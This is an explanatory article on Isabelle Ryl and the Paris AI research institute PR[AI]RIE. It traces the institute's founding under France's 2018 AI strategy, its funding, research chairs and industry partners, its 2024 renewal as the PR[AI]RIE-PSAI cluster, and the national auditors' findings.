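# Isabelle Ryl and PR[AI]RIE, the Paris Artificial Intelligence Research Institute

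## Who Isabelle Ryl is and how PR[AI]RIE was founded

Isabelle Ryl is a French computer scientist and research manager. She co-founded PR[AI]RIE, the PaRis Artificial Intelligence Research InstitutE, and has directed it since October 2018. The institute funds research by selected scientists, who keep their jobs at Paris universities and public research bodies. Companies provide part of the funding. In April 2019 the French government chose PR[AI]RIE as one of four Interdisciplinary Institutes for Artificial Intelligence (3IA), alongside projects in Grenoble, Nice and Toulouse. The cancer research centre Institut Curie reports that PR[AI]RIE has since grown into a larger project, PR[AI]RIE-PSAI, with an endowment of €75 million.

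### A career between laboratories and companies

Ryl took her doctorate in computer science at the University of Lille. She is also a professor there, according to *Isabelle Ryl, Conseillère IA auprès du Président*, a profile by Université PSL (Paris Sciences et Lettres), the Paris university that leads the enlarged institute. She has spent much of her career managing research. She has more than twelve years' experience at Inria, France's national institute for computer science research, according to RAISE Summit's *Isabelle Ryl*, a speaker biography from an AI conference. She directed Inria's Paris centre and served as its deputy chief executive for transfer (getting results out of public laboratories and into companies) and industrial partnerships.

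Her posts outside Inria were mostly of the same kind. She sat on the board of Agoranov, a start-up incubator, from 2011 to 2024, and was vice-president of Cap Digital, a business cluster for digital content and services, from 2014 to 2019. From June 2018 to January 2021 she belonged to the Innovation Council, an interministerial body that sets the priorities of French innovation policy. In 2024 she served on the national AI commission and on a group of experts evaluating Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. She has also coordinated the Paris region's AI research programme, which she spoke about in Cap Digital's *Qu'est-ce que le DIM AI4IDF ?* (2022). By 2018 she had spent years working with both public research and business, which the government wanted its new institutes to bring together.

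### The problem behind the 2018 strategy

President Emmanuel Macron presented a national AI strategy, AI for Humanity, at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018 and promised €1.5 billion of public money over his five-year term. The French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Innovation's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), a press kit from that November, sets two targets for research: a lasting place among the world's top five countries in AI expertise, and first place in Europe. The ministry counted more than 5,000 researchers already working in over 250 teams.

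France had trouble keeping its AI researchers. Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the strategy across the ministries, told members of parliament that, by one estimate, only 22,000 people in the world in 2017 held a doctorate and could work on AI (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). They moved easily and mostly lived in California, China, New York and London. Google, Facebook and DeepMind had hired away many French researchers. Since the government could not stop this, it preferred that the companies open laboratories in Paris, so that their recruits would at least stay in the city. In five years, some of them might found a company, return to public research or teach. This reasoning may help explain why a state-backed French institute would have Amazon, Facebook and Google among its supporters.

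Pailhès said the overall strategy had two main objectives, to locate in France the economic value that AI creates and to defend a European ethical model against political influence from Asia and commercial influence from North America. A little under half of the money, about €700 million, went to research, with about €400 million for defence and €290 million for the economy. He said a research package at one of the new institutes was worth between €250,000 and €1 million, while the most prominent researchers in the United States or Canada could get €5 million to €20 million. The French packages might help keep a good researcher in Paris, but they were unlikely to outbid North American offers.

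The plan for the institutes came from a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned it, and Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) worked on it from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. They proposed a national network of four to six 3IA institutes. In the English version on the strategy's website, AI for Humanity describes places that would cover everything from research to innovation and give students and entrepreneurs direct access to current research.

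Each part of the design addressed part of the staffing problem. The conditions listed by AI for Humanity required every researcher attached to an institute to teach at least one class a year, so that the researchers France kept would train new ones. The government also wanted to double the number of new AI doctorates from 250 to 500 a year. Each bid also had to include a programme for industrial affiliates, with written agreements on who would own the results, and the work had to be interdisciplinary.

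The government chose only four institutes. Guillaume Boudy, who spoke for the state's investment programme when the government announced the winners, said that it was concentrating its funding on the sites the jury considered the most advanced and most visible. Villani's team had also wanted concentration, but with a good geographic and thematic spread, and these two aims conflict. The government partly offset the concentration with separate calls, worth about €20 million each, for individual research chairs and doctoral programmes outside the four institutes.

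### An idea older than the programme

PR[AI]RIE was already in preparation when Villani began his work. Ryl and Jean Ponce, a computer vision researcher at the École normale supérieure who became the institute's first scientific director, gave a short history in slides on the website of the Japanese research centre RIKEN AIP. They date "the idea" to 14 February 2017 and the choice of the name to 28 March. The first industry partner, which they do not name, joined on 25 October 2017.

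The idea for PR[AI]RIE came almost seven months before Villani's mission started and more than thirteen months before Macron's speech. The first company signed up while the mission was still under way.

The slides are a founders' account, written years afterwards, and are the only source for the February date. However, there is good outside evidence for the general order of events. On 3 April 2018, five days after the speech, the carmaker Groupe PSA (2018) announced that it was a founding member of the institute, together with ten other companies and three academic bodies: Inria, PSL and CNRS, the national centre for scientific research. Its press release gives the institute's name with the same capital letters. Two days later, Czech Technical University in Prague (2018) reported that its own AI institute would become a partner, joining a list that already included groups at New York University,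 Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Recruiting eleven companies and several foreign universities would take more than a week, so the work probably began before the speech.

The state had shown interest in AI before then. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *La stratégie IA en France* documents an earlier plan, France IA, which its contributors handed to Macron's predecessor François Hollande, and two members of parliament presented their own AI report in March 2017. PR[AI]RIE does, however, predate the 3IA programme. Villani's model closely resembles the Paris project, but the resemblance is the only evidence that he based one on the other. His report, AI for Humanity's *For a Meaningful AI*, mentions a different precedent, noting that DATAIA, a data science institute at Palaiseau, south of Paris, already met nearly all the criteria for a 3IA.

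Ryl and Ponce date the Villani report to 28 March 2018 and Macron's announcement to the next day, but Institut DATAIA's *Les experts de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018) says Villani gave the president his report on 29 March. Macron promised a network of institutes in "four or five" places. Some readers abroad assumed that PR[AI]RIE was the first of them, and the Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník reported this in *CIIRC ČVUT se stal partnerem nově vzniklého institutu PRAIRIE v Paříži*. This was premature, because the institute had partners and a name but no promise from the state, and it would have to compete for a place.

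### The competition and the opening

The French National Research Agency (ANR) published the call on 25 July 2018. *General Overview* (2020), a presentation by ANITI, the Toulouse institute, gives the fullest timetable. The organisers preselected four sites on 6 November. Toulouse submitted its detailed project on 19 February 2019 and went before the jury on 11 April. The Paris bid went through the same stages, though possibly on different days.

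Ryl became director in October 2018, after the call but before the preselection, when PR[AI]RIE was still a candidate project. That June, she had joined the Innovation Council, which chose the themes of a separate programme of "grand challenges" but did not select the institutes. An international jury reviewed the candidate institutes and sent its recommendations to the steering committee of the 3IA programme.

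Aude Billard, a professor at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, chaired the jury of thirteen, none of whom worked at a French institution. Two members, Kate Crawford and Joëlle Pineau, held jobs at Microsoft and Facebook alongside their university posts, and both companies supported the Paris bid. That link probably made little difference at this stage, because the jury recommended all four preselected projects. The preselection in November had already eliminated the other bids. Other centres, including those of Sorbonne University, Saclay and Nancy, built up AI research with their own funds and without the label.

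The ministers announced the result on 24 April 2019. The French government's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d'Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019) and Ryl and Ponce give this date, though the Toulouse timetable has 26 April. The label ran for four years, with an evaluation after two. The jury also recommended subjects for each site to favour, which for Paris were health, transport and the environment. The state put €75 million into the four institutes together, and expected public and private partners to bring the total to at least €225 million. In November the ministry had given figures of €100 million and €300 million, but the €100 million included money from the ministry's own budget as well as from the investment programme, so the difference is not necessarily a cut.

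The project had three academic founders in April 2018, and Institut Pasteur and Université de Paris had joined them by the time it was selected in the competition. CNRS described the institute as hosted by Inria, Ryl's former employer, with Ponce as scientific director. Université PSL later described one of its own schools, Paris Dauphine, as "a primary impetus" in the founding, in *Universities are ideally placed to train students in Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction to three interviews. Every account that discusses Ryl's role describes her as a co-founder, but none explains who did what in 2017.

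Several months of work remained after April. Pailhès explained that the jury had judged the individual researchers' projects along with the institutes, and that it reviewed some of the projects again once the institutes had won. The jury, the project leaders, ANR, Inria and the research ministry settled the final lists through discussions. Paris had not yet published its list when he spoke on 26 September 2019.

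Ryl and Ponce write that PR[AI]RIE "is inaugurated" on 1 September 2019, whereas PRAIRIE (2019) announced its official inauguration for 2 October. The simplest explanation is that the institute began operating in September and held its ceremony a month later. The heads of CNRS, Inria, PSL and Université de Paris and the deputy head of Institut Pasteur attended the ceremony at Paris Dauphine. PRAIRIE's *Programme* for the day lists speakers from Amazon, DeepMind, Engie and other companies after the academic leaders. The press release names Ryl as director.

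### Her posts since 2024

While director of PR[AI]RIE, Ryl also took on the new post of vice-president for artificial intelligence at PSL in early 2024. According to Université PSL (2024), the university's board approved her appointment on 14 March and she took office on 15 March. The conference biography gives January, but PSL is the better authority because it made the appointment.

By September 2025, Université PSL's organisation chart, *Organigramme*, listed Ryl as AI adviser to the university's president, El Mouhoub Mouhoud, and included no vice-presidency for AI. She has the same title in the July 2026 chart, *Organigramme institutionnel* (2026). PSL does not explain the change in her title in either chart. Biographies that still list her as vice-president are out of date.

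It is a little harder to establish whether she still directs the institute in late 2026, because profiles of this kind are often out of date. ActuIA's *Isabelle Ryl*, an entry in a trade directory, still lists her as head of Inria's Paris centre. Mines ParisTech's *Isabelle Ryl*, which accompanies a course running from October 2026 to June 2027, describes her as director of PR[AI]RIE, but also as a member of the Innovation Council, which she left in January 2021. Université PSL's *Isabelle Ryl, AI Advisor to the President* is better evidence. In May 2026 it described her as co-founder and director, under her current title of adviser, though most of its wording dates from the 2024 announcement.

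PRAIRIE lists her as "Director of PR[AI]RIE-PSAI" among the speakers at the enlarged institute's inauguration. No successor appears in any of these sources, so she is very probably still the director.

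## How the institute works: partners, research chairs and money

The state grant for PR[AI]RIE's 3IA phase ran from September 2019 to December 2023. In those years the institute mainly paid for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to work with the scientists it had selected. The grant was €21.5 million, according to a list of state-funded projects in the Paris region (ANR, 2023). Inria coordinated the project, and the list names Ponce as the person responsible for it.

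### Where the money came from

ANR's 2018 call for bids, *Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle*, limited the state's share to a third of an institute's budget. Public partners and companies each had to contribute at least a third. If Paris kept to these proportions, its grant of €21.5 million implies a total budget of at least €64.5 million, or about €15 million a year. That is in the middle of the €10 million to €20 million range ANR had suggested.

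Not all of this was new money, because public partners could count facilities and staff time as well as cash. Their researchers were to spend half or all of their working time on the institute, so a university could meet much of its share with salaries it was already paying. Companies could also contribute in kind. ANR's *Précisions sur l’appel à manifestations d’intérêt 3IA* (2018) required such contributions to relate directly to the project and to have a value that auditors could trace.

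A bid needed commitments from companies worth 20% of the budget, with a realistic prospect of reaching 33% after three years. The state paid part of its share as a top-up on what companies had contributed, up to a ceiling, so an institute that failed to find donors would also lose public money. Companies could not receive any of the grant.

The trade publication ActuIA later reported a combined budget of €251.5 million for the four institutes, above the €225 million minimum the government had expected in 2019. The partners as a group therefore seem to have contributed their share, but the total does not separate cash from staff time, or Paris's budget from those of the other three.

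### What the partners gave and received

The institute's five academic founders were CNRS, Inria, Institut Pasteur, Université de Paris (now Université Paris Cité) and PSL. They contributed their researchers' time, and Inria also ran the institute's communication, finance and human resources. In return, the founders' scientists got money to hire people.

Sixteen companies backed the institute when it opened, according to PRAIRIE. Most were technology companies: Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Uber, NAVER LABS, Nokia Bell Labs and IDEMIA, which makes identity systems. Groupe PSA, Faurecia and Valeo made cars or car parts. Engie and SUEZ worked in energy and water, and GE Healthcare and Pfizer in medicine. Ten of the sixteen belonged to groups based outside France. The list had changed slightly since the spring, when Institut Pasteur's *Paris-based "PRAIRIE" project selected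 as an Interdisciplinary Institute of Artificial Intelligence (3IA)* listed the drug company Sanofi but not Uber.

These companies mostly got access to people. They could take a problem to a chair holder, meet other companies with similar problems, or host a doctoral student. They did not get exclusive use of the research, because one of PR[AI]RIE's stated aims was to circulate new knowledge freely among scientists. Grégoire Ferré, a senior vice-president at Faurecia, told ActuIA that the institute had helped the company's teams build up their own knowledge, though a sponsor's praise is weak evidence. The French society of automotive engineers also commissioned a course for AI project managers, which took five weeks over five months, with chair holders doing most of the teaching.

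Ryl and Ponce list four governing bodies (a steering committee, a management committee, an affiliate council and a chairs committee) but do not describe their powers. ANR's rules required each institute to have a director, at least one scientist of undisputed international standing in its management, and a simple way for companies to take part, for example through a representative of their club. In Paris, Ryl was the director and Ponce the leading scientist. Jean-Luc Beylat, president of Nokia Bell Labs France, represented the donors' club at the institute's second anniversary in 2021. Jamal Atif, a professor at Paris Dauphine, was deputy scientific director for education, responsible for fitting the institute's teaching into PSL's curriculum.

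Donors did not have the final say on who received a chair. That decision lay with the international jury that had assessed the institutes.

### The chairs

PR[AI]RIE proposed candidates for its chairs, and the jury approved or rejected them. After the first round, the jury was to consider new candidates every six months. ANR told bidders that excellence came first, so a candidate could be local or early in their career. A chair could be part-time, and its subject could lie outside the core of AI.

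The package paid for the holder's team, including doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and technical support. According to Institut Curie's *The PR[AI]RIE institute, specializing in AI, obtains an endowment of €75 million* (2024), each chair at the enlarged institute comes with up to €500,000, and researchers value the arrangement because it lets them recruit without first applying for separate scholarships, often saving several months. The 3IA packages were probably similar in size on average. Dividing the state grant equally among all 2019 holders of either kind of chair gives about €480,000 each, although the institute had other costs and income.

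PRAIRIE opened with 45 chair holders, 36 with full chairs and 9 with springboard chairs, which are smaller packages for early-career scientists. It announced six more springboard researchers in 2021, for an initial three years. Ryl and Ponce count 46 chairs in slides from about 2022 or 2023. By 2025 PRAIRIE's website listed 48 chair holders, 79 doctoral students and 38 postdoctoral researchers, or between two and three junior researchers per chair.

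It is hard to tell how much the institute grew, because neither of the later figures is defined. If they exclude springboard chairs, the number of full chairs rose by a third between 2019 and 2025. If they include them, the total number of chairs rose only from 45 to 48.

Many of the chair holders were already well established. Ryl and Ponce report that six belonged to the French academies of sciences or engineering and at least 15 had grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists. Their average h-index was 43, so a typical holder had published about 43 papers with at least 43 citations each.

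PRAIRIE's *Our research areas* lists twelve fields. Some concern general methods, such as machine learning and optimisation, multi-agent systems and the management of networked data. Others apply AI to images, language or robots, and three are medical: biomedical imaging, genomics and clinical decision support. None is devoted to the environment, one of the three subjects the jury had recommended for Paris. Ryl and Ponce single out health and transport but say the institute is open to other applications.

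One chair holder, Rayan Chikhi of Institut Pasteur, worked with colleagues on a system for searching very large stores of genetic data. They used it to find a new family of coronaviruses and about ten times as many viral species as were previously known, and published the work in *Nature* in 2022. Another chair holder, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, helped propose Catala, a programming language for translating laws into software. Work on Catala revealed a bug in the official program that applies French family benefit rules.

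A lung cancer study comes closest to the mix of disciplines the government had wanted. Only about half of eligible patients respond to immunotherapy, and doctors struggle to predict which ones will. According to PRAIRIE (2024), three chair holders and a lung cancer specialist combined clinical records, scans, tissue slides and genetic data in one statistical model to predict patients' responses. Nicolas Captier obtained the first results during his doctorate at Institut Curie.

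PR[AI]RIE shares the credit for these results with other funders. A cancer research charity co-funded the lung cancer project, and Bhargavan's work on secure cryptographic software, which led to the start-up Cryspen, relied on ERC grants. The chairs went to people who already had laboratories and often other funding, so some of their results would probably have happened without it, though the package made it easier to hire the people who did the work.

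### Gifts and contracts

Companies funded PR[AI]RIE either by donating to its research in general or by signing a bilateral contract with one of the partners for a particular doctorate or postdoctoral project.

The gifts were the riskier part of the plan, because companies could read the published papers without giving anything, and rivals that did give would be paying for work that helped each other. Ryl and Ponce write that they had to persuade companies to fund fundamental research jointly and persuade leading AI researchers to work on the companies' problems. They call this "a gamble" but say "the idea caught on".

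They do not give any amounts, so the best available test of that statement is the number of companies, which is ambiguous. Beylat told ActuIA that more and more companies were taking part. The website later listed 13 industry partners, down from 16 at the opening, but it also listed 6 "associated partners", which brought the total to 19. At least two of the associated partners, Sonio and Descartes & Mauss, were young companies.

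Some evidence suggests that competitors were willing to work together. Valeo, Forvia (Faurecia's parent group) and Stellantis (the carmaker that PSA had merged into) planned a public dataset called Driver in Context with PR[AI]RIE. It was to combine simultaneous recordings from inside and outside a car and be released at a Paris conference in 2023.

Under a contract, the company chooses a subject and gets a researcher to work on it. Many contracts were for CIFRE theses, in which a company employs a doctoral student with a state subsidy and a public laboratory supervises the research. This subsidy is separate from the 3IA grant, so a company that could not receive 3IA money could still benefit from public funding.

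### From a camera company to a thesis

DXOMARK tests and rates cameras, including those in smartphones. It needs a reliable way to judge whether one portrait is better than another, which is difficult because quality depends partly on taste. Nicolas Chahine worked on this problem in a CIFRE thesis with Sira Ferradans of DXOMARK and with Ponce.

DXOMARK's photographers took portraits on smartphones, and everyone who posed signed a transfer of image rights and received a privacy notice. The team replaced names with identifiers and blurred the faces of passers-by. They believed this was the first portrait dataset to comply with the European Union's data protection law and have the informed consent of the people photographed.

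The annotators then compared photographs in pairs, because people tend to give inconsistent answers when asked to score a photograph out of ten. They saw two pictures of the same scene and chose the better one, judging fine detail, colour accuracy, exposure and overall quality separately. The team used all the comparisons to place the pictures of each scene on a single scale.

The scale also revealed a problem, as portraits of people with dark skin clustered near the bottom in some scenes. Chahine and his colleagues considered two explanations: cameras and the AI inside them are known to perform worse on dark skin, and annotators may be more precise when judging faces like those they see every day. The team could not tell from the dataset alone which mattered more, so it set out to recruit a more diverse group of annotators.

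The team presented the dataset, PIQ23, at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2023 and made it available to other scientists for research. DXOMARK, which had the people and equipment to take the photographs, got a method for its core business. Researchers outside the company got data, collected with consent, that they could not easily have gathered themselves. The project is a good argument for the partnership model, but Ponce chose it for a talk about his own work, so it may not be typical.

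Valeo's contract funded more basic research. Computer vision systems usually learn from pictures in which people have marked the objects by hand, and one widely used collection has 328,000 images. For a thesis with Patrick Pérez at Valeo, Huy Vo looked for ways to find objects without such labels. The early methods relied on heavy optimisation, but a later one, which ranks candidate regions of an image, worked on 1.7 million images.

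### Did it attract and keep researchers?

Ryl and Ponce say the institute aims to "bring together, train, attract and retain top talents". This aim matched the government's reason for creating the 3IA network.

Each bid had to name leading researchers who would apply for a chair, and the jury chose the first holders before the institute existed. These rules favoured retaining researchers, so most of the early money was likely to go to scientists who were already in Paris or had close links there. ActuIA reports that the four institutes recruited foreign researchers with brilliant records, but it does not name any or say how many came to Paris.

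There are better figures for students. PSL's AI for the Sciences programme, which Ryl and Ponce present as one of the projects that developed around PR[AI]RIE, offered 26 doctoral grants to international students. The institute also ran a summer school, PAISS, with the Grenoble institute. In 2019 it had 300 participants in Paris, and 22 of them, from 13 countries, received travel or study grants. In 2021 it took place online, with 300 participants from 52 countries. About 60% of PAISS participants were students and a quarter came from industry. These figures do not show how many participants later moved to Paris.

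There is just as little evidence on departures. PRAIRIE's news for 2023 and 2024 mentions one former chair holder, Josef Sivic, who had moved to Czech Technical University in Prague, a public university that was already a partner. He was still working with two of the Paris chair holders on a €15 million European project on brain disease. The website has a page for past chairs, so others have left too, but an institute's news page is unlikely to report that a chair holder has gone to Google. Two springboard researchers, Umut Simsekli in 2021 and Adrien Taylor in 2024, won ERC grants that let them build their own teams, which gave them at least a reason to stay in research.

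Some of the benefit went to foreign companies. Adrien Bardes wrote a CIFRE thesis with Yann LeCun at FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, on systems that learn from images and video without human labels. The French state subsidises CIFRE theses, so it helped train a researcher inside an American company. The government had accepted this kind of exchange when it encouraged such companies to open laboratories in Paris. Bardes also presented the work at open scientific conferences.

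Sonio fits less well with the strategy's aim of keeping AI's economic value in France. The company makes software for prenatal ultrasound, and Stéphanie Allassonnière, a PR[AI]RIE chair holder, co-founded it. In May 2024 Samsung Medison, a South Korean maker of ultrasound machines, announced that it planned to buy the whole company. Sonio was an associated partner of the institute, but this does not mean that the 3IA grant paid for its product.

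### Teaching, and the limits of a research grant

ANR wanted each institute to at least double the number of students trained in AI, but did not let institutes spend the state grant on courses. Funding for courses had to come from public partners or, for professional training, from companies. Universities ran the degrees, and Ryl and Ponce describe PR[AI]RIE's role as a "catalyst". Some of its chair holders taught, and it offered master's students fellowships of up to €1,000 a month. It also helped fund a new PSL master's programme in AI, systems and data.

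This approach could only go so far. In PRAIRIE's *EFELIA-PR[AI]RIE*, slides for a new teaching project, the institute warned that the 3IAs could not train more people unless someone created new posts. The state responded with a separate grant of €8.84 million, which PSL coordinates and which runs from June 2022 to May 2027. The project has these targets:

| | Starting point | Target after five years |
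|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI graduates per year | 65 | 345 |
| University diplomas in AI per year, each worth half a year of full-time study | 75 | 1,270 |
| Trainees in continuing education | 80 | 620 |

A new double degree in AI and organisational science had already drawn 1,200 applications for its 30 places in 2022, 45% of them from girls. Finding enough teachers was harder than attracting students. PSL planned to hire seven lecturers on fixed-term contracts and ten part-time professors for the grant's five years. It also planned to train 150 of its existing academics, 30 a year, to teach AI within their own disciplines, and they are supposed to take over from the temporary staff when the grant ends in 2027. In an earlier trial at Paris Dauphine, academics who took the training had their teaching load cut by a quarter and agreed to create a course in their own field.

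## How the institute was renewed in 2024 and how it has been evaluated

### A grant about to run out

PR[AI]RIE's first state grant ended in December 2023. A French doctorate normally takes three years, so a chair holder who recruited a student in early 2023 was relying on money the state had not yet promised.

In *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, a parliamentary question from April 2023, Philippe Pradal explained that the institute in Nice had started to create new chairs and renew some of the old ones, but its academic and company partners could not commit to recruitment or budgets without a guarantee of support over several years. Part of the state grant depended on company contributions, so the institute could also lose public money if companies held back. The Paris institute worked under the same rules and very probably had the same difficulty, although Pradal discussed only Nice.

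Pradal said that an international jury had reviewed the 3IAs in spring 2022, praised their work and recommended a larger budget, so poor results were not the reason for the uncertainty. Sarah El Haïry, the junior minister who answered him, promised that funding for all four institutes would continue without a break after 2023, but left the details for later.

In April 2023, France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, found that the institutes' four-year grants were too short and that their German equivalents were funded for longer. It restated these findings in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025).

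The government published a call for new projects on 15 June 2023, but the new Paris grant did not start until 1 October 2024, nine months after the old one ended. The Cour reports that temporary funding kept the 3IAs running in the meantime, but does not give the amount.

### The AI cluster call

The call was part of France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan, and the winners would become "AI clusters". ANR's account, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt IA Cluster*, describes two rounds. The first was open only to the four 3IAs, which submitted full applications directly. In the second, other candidates had to send a letter of intent first. ANR received 16 letters and accepted 14 as admissible, and eight candidates went on to submit a full application.

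The four 3IA applications arrived on 28 September 2023. For each project, the chairs of the evaluation committee named three rapporteurs, who wrote their reports independently. The committee discussed the reports on 23 October and sent each applicant eight questions, four common to all projects and four about its own. At the hearings a week later, each team had 30 minutes to present its answers, followed by 45 minutes of discussion. Committee members graded the projects from A to C in nine areas, including training, research, governance, finance and environmental impact.

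Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president of the defence technology company Helsing, co-chaired the committee of 16. Nobody on the 2019 jury had worked at a French institution, but nine members of this committee held posts in France, and some had links to the bids. Sophie Pène was an emeritus professor at Université de Paris, one of the partners in the Paris project. Patrick Pérez had worked on a PR[AI]RIE thesis while at Valeo. Under ANR's rules, members with a conflict of interest could not see the file and had to leave while the others discussed it. ANR does not say which members left for which projects.

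After the October hearings, the committee recommended two of the four 3IAs immediately and asked the other two to change the scale of their projects. ANR does not say which were which. By 19 December all four had a positive recommendation. In the second round the committee rejected three of the eight full applications and eventually recommended the other five.

The state then cut the clusters' total budget from €500 million to €360 million and shortened the projects from seven years to five. That is a 28% cut by ANR's figures, but the Cour gives the original budget as €450 million, which would make it 20%. Annual funding did not fall on either figure. By ANR's figures, it was about €71 million a year under the original terms and €72 million under the new ones.

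On 5 March 2024 the state asked the seven projects that already had a positive recommendation, including the Paris project, to revise their plans. A separate committee of government representatives and the evaluation committee's chairs approved the revisions on 23 April without new hearings. The full committee of experts had assessed a seven-year plan, and it did not meet again to assess the five-year version that the state funded.

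President Macron announced the nine winners on 21 May 2024, and the Prime Minister signed the funding decision on 4 November. ANR names Ryl as the leader of PR[AI]RIE-PSAI and PSL as its coordinating institution. Ponce and Inria held these roles in the 3IA phase.

The Cour says three years passed between the first announcement of the clusters, in November 2021, and the first commitment of money. It blames the delay on the complicated management of France 2030 and the habit of waiting until events such as the VivaTech trade fair to confirm decisions, but accepts that part of it came from the state's wish to assess the projects rigorously. The Cour also says candidates had submitted their bids two years before the money came, but by ANR's dates the gap was about one year.

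### The €75 million grant

PR[AI]RIE-PSAI received the largest of the nine grants, about 21% of the total. Université PSL's *Convention ANR PR[AI]RIE-PSAI* (2025), a summary of the grant contract, lists the grant as €75 million over 60 months (€15 million a year), ending at the end of September 2029. The five academic partners are the same as before.

| Cluster | Lead institution | State grant (€ million) | Private co-funding, according to the Cour des comptes |
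|---|---|---|---|
| PR[AI]RIE-PSAI | Université PSL | 75 | 33% |
| MIAI Cluster | Université Grenoble Alpes | 70 | 36% |
| Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 | Institut Polytechnique de Paris and HEC Paris | 70 | 43% |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne University | 35 | 42% |
| ENACT | Université de Lorraine | 30 | 48% |
| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | 20 | 220% |
| ANITI | Université de Toulouse | 20 | 20% |
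| 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030 | Université Côte d'Azur | 20 | 222% |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | 20 | 45% |

This grant is separate from the €75 million that the state gave to all four 3IAs together in 2019. PR[AI]RIE received €21.5 million in the first phase, equal to about 29% of that sum. Its share of the original money may be slightly lower, because ANR added €3 million to the Nice grant in 2022 and may have increased the Paris grant too. Over the 52 months of the first phase, €21.5 million comes to about €5 million a year. The new grant therefore triples the institute's annual funding from the state, although it also has to support teaching, which the 3IA grant could not pay for.

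In 2019 the institute was the only 3IA in the Paris region, which now has four of the nine clusters and €200 million of the €360 million. Some winners got less than they wanted. Grenoble had originally asked for nearly €100 million, according to AEF info's *Clusters IA*, and the Nice institute said it would have to rework its financial plan.

The Cour does not explain what its co-funding percentages measure. They cannot be shares of a total budget, because two of them are above 100%. They probably compare company pledges with the state grant. If so, companies promised PR[AI]RIE-PSAI about €25 million. The 3IA rules had required companies to provide at least as much as the state, so their contribution relative to the state's would have fallen a great deal. This reading is uncertain because Sorbonne University announced more than €32 million from its industrial partners, according to News Tank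 Éducation & Recherche's *IA Cluster* (2024), which is far more than 42% of its grant.

### What PSL promised and what exists so far

In Université PSL's *IA Cluster*, its announcement of the grant, the university promised a complete path from bachelor's degree to doctorate, along with continuing education. It would strengthen some existing courses, including the double degree in AI and organisational science. It would also add an international bachelor's degree, a master's in AI and Society, and professional courses. Research would spread to every discipline, especially the humanities and the arts. By 2030 the partners would "multiply" the number of new theses each year, both in AI itself and in AI combined with another subject, and would help 50 new deep-tech companies to emerge. (Deep-tech companies build products on recent scientific research and usually need years of investment before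 they make money.)

Only PSL's promise about companies includes a number. PSL gave neither a starting point nor a target for its theses, so it will be hard to tell whether it has kept its promise about them. Among the other winners, the Lorraine cluster aimed for 150 theses in 2030 and Toulouse for 450 additional specialists a year, according to News Tank.

Fifty companies is a very ambitious target. The Cour counted six start-up projects from all four 3IAs, three of which led to a company. That count may be too narrow, since PR[AI]RIE chair holders were involved in at least two start-ups, Sonio and Cryspen. Inria's national start-up programme may be a better comparison. It helped create just over 60 companies between 2020 and 2024. PR[AI]RIE-PSAI would have to nearly match that on its own, and its grant ends before 2030. Applicants in this competition had good reason to promise a lot. The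 Hi! PARIS cluster said it would help produce 100 "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion, by 2030. The Cour counted 16 French unicorns using AI in 2025.

There is less evidence of what the institute has delivered, and most of it concerns teaching. Around the start of the new grant, PRAIRIE's website listed four master's programmes, two professional courses and one post-master's degree, but no bachelor's degree. Université PSL announced two new AI programmes in February 2025. Its *Press review* lists articles about them from Le Monde Informatique and other outlets, but gives only the headlines, which do not name the programmes. The programmes may be the international bachelor's and the master's in AI and Society, since PSL had planned to launch its Paris School of AI that September.

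The enlarged institute held its inaugural event on 12 June 2025 at PariSanté Campus, a digital health centre in Paris. Samuel Bianchini, an artist who teaches at the École des Arts Décoratifs, opened the event by presenting an art project, according to PR[AI]RIE-PSAI's *PR[AI]RIE–PSAI is officially launched!* (2025). This was a small sign of the promised interest in the arts. Counts of new theses or start-ups since October 2024 do not seem to be public.

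The contract provides for outside checks. After six months, in spring 2025, the partners had to submit an action plan with milestones and indicators and explain how they would run the project. ANR was to review the project's management three months later. The results of these two checks do not appear to be public either. The main evaluation comes after three years, in autumn 2027, when the partners will have two years of funding left.

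### What the national auditors found

In its first report, in April 2023, the Cour was favourable to the idea behind the 3IAs. It concluded that the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind, and that the institutes had begun to structure a field that universities had not treated as a separate discipline. But it wanted the centres to work together more closely, and it asked the state to clarify how the 3IAs differed from the AI centres without the label and to revise the length of their funding.

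The second report, in November 2025, contains very little about PR[AI]RIE alone. The Cour credits it with 48 of the 150 chairs in the 3IA network, the most of the four institutes and one more than Nice. It lists the new cluster's specialities as health, society and digital humanities, but not transport or the environment, which the 2019 jury had recommended for Paris along with health. It records the grant and names two private co-funders, Facebook France and GE Healthcare. The Cour does not assess the institute's research or management, so its praise and criticism of the programme are not judgements of Ryl's institute.

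The Cour reports Inria's estimates that, in four years, the four 3IAs brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. Inria had a stake in these results because it coordinated the research part of the national strategy and was a partner in PR[AI]RIE.

The Cour criticized the 2019 jury for paying too much attention to the proposed projects and too little to the strength of the universities behind them, and so leaving out a major one, Paris-Saclay. The institutes signed their agreements only in summer 2020 and, according to the Cour, did not really start until 2021. This seems inconsistent with the Paris institute's opening in autumn 2019, when it already had 45 chair holders. Perhaps many of them had the title well before they had the money to recruit.

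The Cour also reports that only 8% of the 3IA chairs (about 12 of the 150) were international, and that wider efforts to bring AI researchers to France fell short of the state's ambitions. Some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with settling in. The Cour does not say how many of the international chairs were in Paris.

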